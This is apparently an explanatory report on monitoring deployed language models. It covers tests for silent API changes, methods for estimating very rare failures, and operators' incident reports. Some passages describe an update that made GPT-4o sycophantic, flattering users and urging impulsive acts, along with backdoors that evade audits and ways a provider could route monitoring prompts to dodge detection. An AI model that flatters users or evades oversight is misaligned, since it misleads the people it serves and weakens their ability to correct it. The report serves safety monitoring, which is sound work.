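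2 × (average distance between old and new tokens) − (average distance among old tokens) − (average distance among new tokens)

If the old and new tokens come from the same distribution, these terms cancel except for sampling error. Suppose a model answers a prompt with one of two tokens whose vectors are one unit apart. If the share of one token rises from 50% to 60%, the energy distance is 2 × 0.1² = 0.02.

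The monitor adds up the distances for all prompts and uses random shuffles to calculate a p-value. It takes a new fingerprint every few hours and uses e-values, the kind of evidence that betting tests accumulate, to combine the p-values over time. When the evidence passes a threshold, the monitor records a change and makes the latest fingerprint the new baseline.

Leshin and colleagues tested the monitor on models they hosted themselves. It detected a switch to another model family, a version upgrade, new serving software and a reduction in numerical precision from 16 to 8 bits at the first fingerprint after each change. It took 18 fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. The monitor raised no false alarms in these tests.

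They also monitored several providers of the same open model, Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct. In November 2025, they detected no changes in the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's creator, while nearly every fingerprint of DeepInfra's endpoint triggered an alarm. The fingerprints were distinctive enough to identify which provider was serving the model. A user who has tested a model at one provider therefore can't assume that it behaves identically at another.

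DeepInfra's results also show a weakness of comparing each fingerprint with a single baseline. A provider may send requests to a varying mix of machines and software, which makes an endpoint permanently unstable. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that this can make a change hard to distinguish from normal variation.

### Auditing a behaviour instead of the first token

First-token tests show that something has changed but not whether users would care. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that compares whole responses on a behaviour the auditor chooses, such as toxicity. A grader scores each response from 0 to 1, and the test compares the original model's scores with the current model's on the same prompts.

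The test uses bets, like several of the detectors described earlier. A small neural network φ learns from earlier prompts to tell the two sets of scores apart. For each new prompt, the original model's response gets a score b and the current model's response gets a score b′. The gambler's capital is then multiplied by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

where φ always lies between −1/2 and 1/2, and ε is the tolerance. The alarm goes off at a capital of 20, which again corresponds to a false-alarm probability of at most 5%.

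Dividing by e^ε reduces the payoff of each bet, so the gambler can profit in the long run only if the average difference between φ(b) and φ(b′) is greater than ε. The distance between the two models' behaviour is the largest average difference that any permitted network can produce. If that distance is 0.04, the test needs at least 76 prompts on average with no tolerance and at least 325 with a tolerance of 0.03.

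Richter and colleagues first tested for any change in toxicity, with the tolerance set to zero. They removed the safety training from three open models and saved ten versions of each along the way. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the least altered version almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. When they compared each original model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

They then set the tolerance to 0.0038, the distance that resulted from changing Llama 3's temperature and other sampling settings. Five versions that they had trained on tasks unrelated to toxicity exceeded this tolerance, and the test detected all five. The most toxic model in the comparison was a version trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences. It was more toxic than the model that someone had deliberately trained to refuse less. The test detected a model less often as the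 researchers raised the tolerance towards that model's actual distance.

For translation, the tolerance was the difference between Llama 3's scores with and without a few examples in the prompt. With 8-billion-parameter models, adding the examples raised the average score on BLEU, a measure of similarity to a reference translation, from 0.168 to 0.177. Replacing Llama 3 with Aya-23, a multilingual model that scored 0.297, triggered an alarm in nearly every run after 100 prompts.

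The result was different for larger models. Adding examples to the prompt raised Llama 3 70B's score from 0.079 to 0.121, so the tolerance was about eight times as high. Without examples, Aya-23 35B scored 0.123, 55% more than Llama 3, but the test raised no alarm in ten runs of up to 600 prompts. An auditor should base the tolerance on how large a change would matter to users rather than on the effect of a different prompt, which can be very large.

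The table compares how many new responses the four methods used.

| Method | What the monitor reads | New responses per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Log Probability Tracking | log-probabilities of the first token | 10 (24 in live use) |
| B3IT | first token | 15 |
| Stability Monitor | first token | 800 |
| Behavioural audit | whole response and a grader's score | about 100 to 4,000 |

### Harmless alarms and missed harms

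Any of these tests can flag a harmless change. On one endpoint, Log Probability Tracking flagged a change in which the tokens' text differed but their probabilities were the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the provider converts tokens to text. Stability Monitor flagged Parasail's switch to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. Even the behavioural audit flags improvements, as it did when Aya-23 translated better than Llama 3. Chauvin argues in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that small changes are fine as long as providers disclose them, so that users can check whether their applications still work.

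Allowing for harmless differences between providers can make a test much less sensitive. *API-TAIL* (2026) examines providers that secretly send some requests to a cheaper model. Honest providers also differ, because they choose their own temperatures, default instructions and repetition penalties. When the researchers set alarm thresholds high enough to allow for these differences, MET never detected a substitute that answered 10% of 200 requests.

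*API-TAIL* runs its own copy of the advertised model and measures how unlikely each response is under that model. Most honest settings shift all responses together, so it adjusts the temperature to fit the whole batch and then counts the responses that are still very unlikely. It detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings, with false-alarm rates of at most 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints. However, it requires the model's weights, and in one setting it never detected an older version of the same model.

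The opposite error, missing a harmful change because it doesn't affect the chosen prompts, is more serious. First-token tests work because changes such as fine-tuning usually alter weights throughout a model, so an update that makes answers about drug doses worse may also shift the log-probabilities for "x". But a provider could send only medical questions to a different model, or change the documents that the model consults for them, without affecting the response to "x". A first-token test can also miss changes that appear later in a response, such as a setting that makes answers shorter.

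A provider could also recognise the monitoring prompts and keep sending them to the old model. Chauvin and colleagues consider this risky for the provider, because users might notice inconsistencies elsewhere. Providers can also obstruct monitoring unintentionally. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter, which makes single-token queries impossible there.

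Richter and colleagues say that their audit is not designed to find highly isolated changes such as backdoors, which cause bad behaviour only in response to a particular trigger. Rare failures are similarly hard to detect. If the failure rate in the example service doubles from 1 to 2 in 10,000 and nothing else changes, the distance between the old and new scores is at most 0.0001, well below the toxicity test's tolerance of 0.0038. With this tolerance and ordinary prompts, the failure rate would have to rise at least 39-fold, to 39 in 10,000, before the audit could reliably detect the change.

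First-token tests are still useful for deciding when to look more closely, which is how Chauvin and colleagues recommend using theirs. They complement the input triggers in "Deciding when to pay for labels", which miss a model update when users' questions stay the same. At 0.86 alarms per endpoint per year, an operator could run a thorough check after each one, but the trigger would be useless for an endpoint that changes nearly every time it is fingerprinted.

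As with an input trigger, that check needs far fewer labels if it covers only inputs known to be risky. If the model's error rate on dose questions has risen from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100, collecting 20-to-1 evidence for the higher rate takes about 770 labelled answers to different dose questions, on average. With prompts drawn from ordinary traffic, it would take about 78,000 labelled answers.

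## Estimating failure rates too low to observe directly

Some failures are severe enough to worry an operator even at a rate of 1 in 10 million. In the example service, that is one failure every ten days. Ruling out this rate with the rule of three takes 30 million checks without a failure, or 82 years at 1,000 checks a day. A grader that points people to suspicious outputs helps only after failures have begun. Researchers have therefore developed methods that measure how close a model comes to failing, or that deliberately make failures more common and calculate the original rate from the result.

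### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A failure rate of 1 in 10 million can arise in very different ways. At one extreme, 1 input in 10 million always causes the failure and the rest never do. At the other, every input causes it in 1 of every 10 million outputs, which is possible because a language model chooses its words partly at random. Many cases lie in between, such as 1 input in 10,000 causing the failure in 1 of every 1,000 outputs.

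When only a few inputs cause failures, those inputs are hard to find, but the operator then needs only a handful of outputs from each. When failures instead come from random word sampling, the operator can test almost any relevant input but needs an enormous number of outputs from it.

Both patterns occur in practice. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, tested OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b on about 100,000 variants of one arithmetic problem. About 82% of its errors occurred on variants containing the fraction 2/7. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found the opposite pattern when they sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The model gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next token, but it gave at least one harmful response to 74%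 of them when it answered each request 10,000 times with ordinary random sampling.

### Forecasting from the riskiest inputs

Jones and colleagues developed a forecast for rare inputs. It starts from each input's elicitation probability, its chance of producing a failure. An input with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 will almost certainly pass an ordinary test, but it is much closer to failure than an input at 1 in a billion. The forecast uses this difference in four steps:

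1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test input.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of inputs above it.
4. Extend the line to inputs rarer than any in the test.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the highest values in a sample. The line implies that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of inputs grows tenfold. Suppose a test of 1,000 inputs from the example service gives the first two rows below. The value of −log₁₀ p falls by a third, from 6 to 4, so the forecast multiplies it by two-thirds at each later step.

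| Share of inputs that are riskier | −log₁₀ p | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.8 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.2 | 6.5% | forecast |

If the linear trend continues, the service will produce about 1.3 of these failures a day, and 90% of them will come from the riskiest 0.1% of inputs. A test that samples one output for each of 1,000 inputs would have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

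Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 questions about each and forecast from test sets of 100 to 1,000 questions. To save compute, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful response, which takes a single pass through the model. They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a log-normal distribution to all the test questions instead of a line to the riskiest ten. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so 1 means a factor of ten.

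| Forecast quantity | Line through the ten riskiest | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest question | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of questions above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test questions | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the riskiest question, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Since the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. Forecasts were more accurate with larger test sets, and 86% were within a factor of ten when forecasting from 900 questions to 90,000.

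The method also worked in a smaller test that was closer to real use. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 questions from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of the instructions. The average error for the riskiest question was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. This approach needs no access to the model's probabilities, but the test took over a million responses.

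### Why the forecast can be too high or too low

The forecasts for the riskiest question were too low only 34% of the time, so they more often overstated the risk. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (2026) traces this to a bias built into the method, which Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain in detail in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as one that about 1 input in 1,000 exceeds. The true share varies by chance, and on a logarithmic scale it averages about 1 in 1,780. For the tenth-highest score the average is 1 in 105, close to the 1 in 100 that the method assumes. The method therefore overestimates how often inputs exceed the highest score, which makes the line too steep and the forecast too high.

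A missing kind of input has the opposite effect. Suppose 1 input in 100,000 asks about a particular combination of drugs, and the model gives a dangerous answer to 30% of these questions. A test of 1,000 inputs has a 99% chance of including no such questions, but the service receives about ten a day and gives dangerous answers to about three of them. A line fitted to the riskiest of the other inputs can't account for these failures.

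Such errors also occur with real user prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts that had been marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for 2,050 others, although the second set was only eight times as large. Jones and colleagues had generated all their questions about a substance from a single instruction to one model. Real users' prompts are more varied, which may explain why the forecast did worse on them.

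Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make the forecast accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game in which a small language model must not reveal a password, the training cut the squared error about 60-fold. On the real toxic prompts, a gentler version cut it about threefold. The training needs safeguards, because a model can also become more predictable by becoming worse. Without safeguards, the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Developers can use this method but their customers can't, because it requires many scored inputs and permission to retrain the model.

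### Searching for inputs that cause failures

If an operator can generate test inputs, it can learn which ones tend to cause failures and test those more often. Kim and colleagues did this with arithmetic problems that have blanks for names and numbers. Their procedure first fills the blanks at random. After each of ten rounds, it raises the probability of the values that appeared in failures. It then corrects for the uneven selection with the same kind of weights an operator can use when choosing which real outputs to check.

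The paper's title refers to 99.999% reliability, or at most 1 failure in 100,000. For one combination of model and problem, the procedure needed 156 times fewer test problems than random selection to reach the same precision. For every other combination, it reduced the number by a factor of 17 or less, and for a few it made no reduction.

The savings are larger when fewer failures lie outside the risky inputs. If 1% of inputs cause 80% of the failures, the best split of tests between risky and other inputs reduces the number needed by a factor of only 3.5, compared with 17 if they cause 98%. Kim and colleagues mostly let a model answer each problem several times and counted a failure only if the majority answer was wrong. This removes many chance errors but leaves the systematic ones. With 16 answers per vote, the best combination reduced the number of tests needed by a factor of 156, but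 with four it saved almost nothing.

Models that look equally good on ordinary tests can have different failure rates when measured this way. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025% of variants and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 0.061%. For combinations of model and problem with no observed failures, the study could give only an upper limit of about 5 in a million, based on plain counting. The procedure needs to find some failures before it can learn anything. It also requires a description of all possible inputs and how common each is, which exists for arithmetic templates but not for the questions people send to a chatbot.

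When such a search finds no failures, the estimate is zero, which is a dangerous error in a safety test. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied very small models that always choose their most likely token, and events triggered by between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion inputs. Searches often found no inputs that triggered the rarest events.

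Parulekar and Liu instead search among the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Their method, a form of multilevel splitting, replaces one very rare event with a chain of more common ones. For example, a probability of 1 in a billion can be split into nine steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10. At each step, the method keeps the activations closest to the event, makes new variants of them, and measures what share reach the next level.

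They also show that the best estimator depends on how heavily each kind of error is penalized. One common scoring rule gives a penalty of 6.7 for an estimate that is ten times too low and 1.4 for one that is ten times too high. Under rules like this, an older method that tends to overestimate did better than theirs. When errors in both directions counted roughly the same, their method did better on two of three models and about equally well on the third.

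### Sampling from an altered model

If a given input causes a failure only once in 100,000 outputs, the operator can draw outputs from an altered copy of the model in which the failure is common. Importance sampling then corrects for the alteration, as it does for an uneven choice of real outputs. Here the weight of each failure is a likelihood ratio:

weight = probability of this output under the original model / probability under the altered model

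The probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so anyone who can run both models can calculate it exactly for each model. As before, the estimate is the sum of the failures' weights divided by the number of outputs drawn.

Take one question about a drug dose, to which the original model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 outputs. Suppose the altered copy does so 20% of the time. An operator who labels 1,000 outputs from the copy will find about 200 dangerous answers. If each of these is 20,000 times less probable under the original model, its weight is 0.00005, and the estimate is

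200 × 0.00005 / 1,000 = 0.00001

which is the correct rate. A direct sample of 1,000 outputs from the original model would contain no failure 99% of the time.

Angell and colleagues made failures more common by adjusting a model's activations. They chose the adjustment that gave the least variable estimates, because an altered model that differs too much from the original produces erratic weights. On the 313 harmful requests, 1,000 outputs per request from the altered models generally gave the same rates as 10,000 from the originals. The method also worked for sycophancy and invented facts. It needed 10 to 20 times fewer outputs than direct sampling and could estimate rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 outputs.

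Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request can greatly change the probability of failure. They had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to get around the target's safeguards. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful response from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about 1 in a million to 19%. An operator therefore needs estimates for many inputs and wordings. Angell and colleagues combined the two approaches by using the estimates for 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst case among the rest. The predictions were reliable, but they covered a group little more than twice as large as the one they were based on.

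**Long outputs.** Small differences between the two models add up as an output gets longer. Suppose the models' probabilities typically differ by 5% at each token and these differences are independent. After 500 tokens, the weights are so uneven that 1,000 outputs are equivalent to only about 290 equally weighted ones. After 5,000 tokens, a few very large weights dominate the estimate, and the 1,000 outputs are equivalent to less than one. This seriously limits the method for AI agents, whose outputs can be far longer.

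In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) try to control the weights while creating the altered model. They train a copy to produce the event more often and limit the training when the weights become too uneven. The training needs no examples of the event, which are hard to obtain when it is very rare. They tested the method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as 1 in a billion.

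For one family of events, defined by whether certain tokens appear in an output, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling at probabilities below 1 in 10 million, even counting training. With only 128 outputs per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates for such events were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. However, the larger of the two models tested had only 2.6 billion parameters, and a token's presence is much easier to define and steer towards than a harmful action by an agent.

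In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of building an altered one. They cut an output off at some point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the new version by a rule that favours the rare property. Repeating this many times produces a collection of unusual outputs, which they reweight. They used the method to study how often a tiny model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, it never produced one.

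### Extending a trend from common failures to rare ones

Logit-path extrapolation also uses a less safe version of the model, but does not reweight individual outputs. At each step, it blends the scores (logits) that the two versions give to possible next tokens. Failures occur more often as the blend gives more weight to the less safe version. The operator measures the failure rate at several blends where failures are common and extends the trend to the original model.

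The logarithm of the failure rate rises roughly in a straight line with strength until failures become very common. If the failure rate is 10% at a strength of 4, 1% at 3 and 0.1% at 2, the line gives 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000, for the original model at 0. The line is not guaranteed to stay straight below the strengths that were measured.

Reichherzer and colleagues tried this on their test of whether a model compares secret tokens safely. They measured four strengths with 4,096 outputs in total, about 87 times fewer than they needed for direct counts. The line came within a factor of about 2.5 of the direct counts for the model both before and after its safety fine-tuning, which they attribute partly to luck. Their own method, ALE (Amplify, Locate, Estimate), needs labels at only one strength:

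1. **Amplify.** Reverse the change that safety fine-tuning made to the model's next-token probabilities, and go further in the same direction.
2. **Locate.** Generate unlabelled outputs at a range of strengths and use the KL divergence from the unamplified model to choose one where failures should be common but not nearly universal.
3. **Estimate.** Label 1,024 outputs at that strength to measure the failure rate there, and use the failures' token probabilities to calculate the slope of the line.

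The last step works because the token probabilities show how quickly each failure would become less likely if the amplification were slightly weaker. Averaging these changes over all failures gives the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate. In the secret-token test, the chosen strength produced 124 failures in 1,024 outputs, enough to estimate both the rate and the slope.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts for 41 rates at which versions of Qwen3-8B wrote insecure code. ALE's estimates were within a factor of three for 37 of these rates, and the typical error was a factor of about 1.4. The method worked for rates as low as a few in 100,000. However, when the line runs from a failure rate of 12% down to 1 in 100,000, a 10% error in the slope changes the estimate by a factor of 2.6.

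### Failures that the altered model does not amplify

Altering a model may make one form of a failure common and leave another as rare as before. Suppose the original model gives two kinds of dangerous answer to the dose question. It recommends an overdose 9 times in a million and a harmful combination of drugs once in a million. The altered copy recommends the harmful combination 20% of the time, but an overdose still only 9 times in a million.

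About 99% of batches of 1,000 outputs will contain no overdose and will give an estimate of 1 in a million, which is ten times too low. In the remaining batches, one overdose with a weight of 1 will raise the estimate to about 1 in 1,000, which is 100 times too high. The estimates are correct on average over many batches, but almost every individual estimate is wrong. The operator gets no warning of this, because 200 harmful combinations with nearly equal weights look like excellent data.

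Reichherzer and colleagues observed this in their tests on longer pieces of code. For each task, they checked what share of the original model's failures consisted of programs that also appeared among the amplified failures. The table gives each estimate divided by the directly counted rate, so 1 is perfect. The reweighted estimates use the same labelled outputs as ALE.

| Share of failures that also appeared under amplification | Counted rate per 100,000 | ALE | Reweighting |
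|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 1.3 | 0.01 |
| 0% | 10 | 0.9 | 11 |
| 12% | 8 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 90% | 390 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| 97% | 19 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

Reweighting was generally better when amplification reproduced nearly all of the original failures. Otherwise, ALE was much closer in most cases, because it requires the trend to continue but does not require a sample of every form of failure. Its estimate was still off by a factor of eight in one such case. An operator cannot calculate the share in the first column, because that requires the failures that are too rare to collect. Reichherzer and colleagues therefore report both estimates from the same batch. A large gap between them is a warning, but they can agree even when both miss a form of failure.

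### Sampling only the original model

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of this risk by drawing every token from the original model. The method pauses generation at several points and groups the unfinished outputs by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then copies outputs in small groups and drops some from large ones, so that roughly the same number continue from each group, and adjusts the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

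Suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished outputs look risky and 1% of risky outputs end in failure. Ordinary sampling would continue each of the ten once and find 0.1 failures on average. If the method instead makes 500 continuations from them, it will find about five failures. The 500 continuations represent the ten risky outputs, which are 1% of the sample, so each continuation has a weight of 0.01 / 500, or 0.00002. The estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.00002, or 1 in 10,000.

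Bad grouping makes the estimates noisier but doesn't bias them. On a small story-writing model that wrote toxic stories at a rate of about 1.2 in 100,000, the best version was about twice as efficient as direct sampling. It grouped outputs by the model's internal representations early on and by a toxicity grader's scores later. Using the grader's scores throughout was less efficient than direct sampling, because the beginning of a story is a poor predictor of how toxic the end will be. Even with the best version, the standard deviation of the estimates was 1.6 times the rate itself with 14,336 outputs per run.

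The method can also reuse existing outputs when the definition of a failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after generating the outputs, which raised the true rate from 4 to 29 in 100,000. The existing outputs gave new estimates within 1% to 14% of the true rate. Two methods that had steered towards the original definition gave estimates about 60% too low.

### Using the estimates for monitoring

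Most of these methods require much more access than a customer gets through an API. The table lists what each one needs and the rarest events for which its developers checked its estimates against an independent measurement.

| Method | Access needed | Rarest events checked |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast from the riskiest inputs | token probabilities, or many outputs per input | about 1 in 90,000 inputs |
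| Learned choice of inputs (Kim and colleagues) | outputs only, but a full description of possible inputs | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Adjusted activations (Angell and colleagues) | model weights | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Trained copy (Yang and colleagues) | model weights and training | 1 in a billion, on small models |
| ALE | full token probabilities from two versions | a few in 100,000 |
| Weighted Ensemble | internal representations and control over generation | about 1 in 100,000 |

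The few log-probabilities that some APIs return are not enough for ALE. A customer can still estimate elicitation probabilities by sampling the same input many times, as Jones and colleagues did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. For probabilities too low to estimate this way, the customer depends on the provider or an auditor with the same level of access.

An estimate for a fixed set of inputs also becomes outdated when users ask different questions. To estimate the failure rate over current traffic, the operator needs a fresh random sample of inputs. Drawing 500 altered outputs for each of 1,000 inputs would require 500,000 labels, or 500 days of work in the example service. ALE's formulas allow one altered output per input, which would require only 1,000 labels, or one day of work, but Reichherzer and colleagues tested the formulas only on fixed prompts. A sample of 1,000 inputs will still usually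 miss any given kind of input that makes up 1 in 100,000 of the traffic.

A grader could judge all 500,000 outputs, but importance sampling does not remove the grader's false flags, which would still far outnumber such rare failures. People would have to check the flagged outputs, starting with those that have the largest weights.

The operator also has to repeat the estimate whenever the model changes. With importance sampling, the operator can reuse the labelled outputs from the altered copy by calculating their probabilities under the updated model and replacing the old weights. This requires no new labels. If the average weight of the 200 dangerous answers in the dose example doubles, so does the estimated failure rate. ALE likewise uses one labelled batch to estimate failure rates before and after fine-tuning. But the recalculated estimate will miss any new kind of dangerous answer absent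 from the old batch, so after a major update it is safer to make a new altered copy and label its outputs.

Estimates with errors of up to a factor of three can reveal a tenfold rise in the failure rate between two versions, but not a doubling. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that importance sampling deliberately causes many failures, which may be dangerous if they are severe. An operator estimating how often an agent deletes a production database should therefore run the altered copy where it cannot reach a real database.

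Jones and colleagues suggest using the highest elicitation probability in live traffic as a continuous warning signal. Measuring the probability of a fixed harmful response takes one pass through the model per input and no labels. In the earlier example, suppose the elicitation probability that 1 input in 1,000 exceeds rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, while the probability that 1 input in 100 exceeds stays the same. The forecast for the riskiest of a million inputs then rises from 6.5% to 42%, possibly before any user has seen a failure. The signal could also cause false alarms, because the forecast depends on only ten scores and one unusual input can move it. Jones and colleagues did not test the signal on live traffic, so its false-alarm interval is unknown.

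## How changes in deployed models have been noticed

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. They asked both versions whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

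The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study had measured a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. All 500 numbers in the first test were prime. When they tried composite numbers, the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime", so neither was working out the answer. The programming test counted code as broken if the model had put formatting marks around it, which the June version often did. Chen, Zaharia and Zou later repeated the first test with equal numbers of primes and composites and still found a fall in accuracy, from 84% to 51%. The objection therefore explains much of the original result, but perhaps not all of it. The formatting marks were still a real failure for customers whose software ran GPT-4's code directly.

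Operators have since published their own accounts of several declines, giving causes and dates. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), which covers faults at Anthropic, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026).

| Change | Reach or size | Dates | Days until the fix |
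|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o becomes flattering | all ChatGPT users of the model | 25 to 28 April 2025 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 requests go to the wrong servers | 0.8% of requests, later up to 16% | 5 August to 4 September 2025 | 30 |
| Some Claude models produce stray characters | no figure given | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | 8 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 loses its likeliest next token | no figure given | 25 August to 4 September 2025 | 10 |
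| Claude Code reasons less by default | users who kept the default | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | 34 |
| Claude Code loses its earlier reasoning | sessions left idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | 15 |
| Claude Code gets a length limit | 3% drop on one evaluation | 16 to 20 April 2026 | 4 |

Only the first of these changes came from retraining a model. The rest came from servers, settings and software around the model.

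### Flattery that test users liked

The GPT-4o update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI had combined several changes to training, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

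Before the release, the standard evaluations looked good. In OpenAI's A/B test, the small number of users who received the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the positive results. It completed the rollout on a Friday. By Sunday, early usage, internal signals and user feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began to restore the old version on Monday.

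A larger A/B test would probably not have helped OpenAI catch the model's flattery. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among other measures, and the company had also used those ratings in training the model. If users reward flattery, adding more users only strengthens the apparent evidence that the update is an improvement. The statistical methods for detecting a rise in the failure rate all require someone to define the failure first, and OpenAI's release tests did not yet count flattery as a failure.

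### Serving faults that reached few requests

Anthropic's faults in 2025 were much harder to see in an average. From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a version with a longer context window (the amount of text a model can process at once). On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers made the error far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) also reports. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but engineers did not immediately connect them with the change.

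The misrouting harmed some users more than others, because a conversation that had gone to a wrong server once would probably go there again. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. The share of affected requests never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Two customers could therefore give different but accurate reports of whether the same model had become worse.

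The other two faults affected how some servers chose the next token. One occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer. The other was a bug in the compiler, the software that translates code for the chip. It caused a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens to sometimes drop the most likely one. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this bug until engineers removed the workaround in August. After that, the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result.

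Anthropic admitted that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting" (quoted in Willison, *Anthropic*, 2025). One reason is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and an evaluation that scores only the final answer will count such a run as a pass. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. In its incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped it find and isolate the faults.

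Dilution alone would have defeated most evaluations. If a fault reaches a share s of requests and lowers the pass rate on them by d, the overall pass rate falls by only s × d. Suppose the normal pass rate is 50%, the operator knows it exactly, and the fault lowers it by 10 percentage points wherever it strikes. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall with a 5% false-positive rate, the operator needs about 1.96/(s × d)² test runs:

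| Share of requests affected | Fall in the overall pass rate | Test runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.08 points | 3.1 million |
| 16% | 1.6 points | 7,700 |
| 100% | 10 points | 196 |

The last row also applies to a test of the faulty servers alone. An operator who tests each group of servers separately needs about 200 runs per group instead of three million in total. Anthropic has promised more sensitive evaluations and will run them continuously on its production systems. Running them there is necessary because a test that bypasses the production routing cannot detect a routing error. But the evaluations would still miss a fault like the one in early August if they reported only one average for the whole service.

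Stray characters are easier to detect because a short script can search every output for them. Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

### Changes in the software around the model

In March and April 2026, three changes made Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worse. The first was a deliberate reduction in the default reasoning effort, from high to medium, on 4 March. Users had complained that the agent sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, and Anthropic's internal tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people kept the default, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

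The second change was meant to make old Claude Code sessions cheaper to resume by clearing the model's earlier reasoning once after an hour of inactivity. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning again at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users noticed that it was forgetful, repeated itself and used tools oddly. The code had passed human and automated review, several kinds of software tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated internal experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

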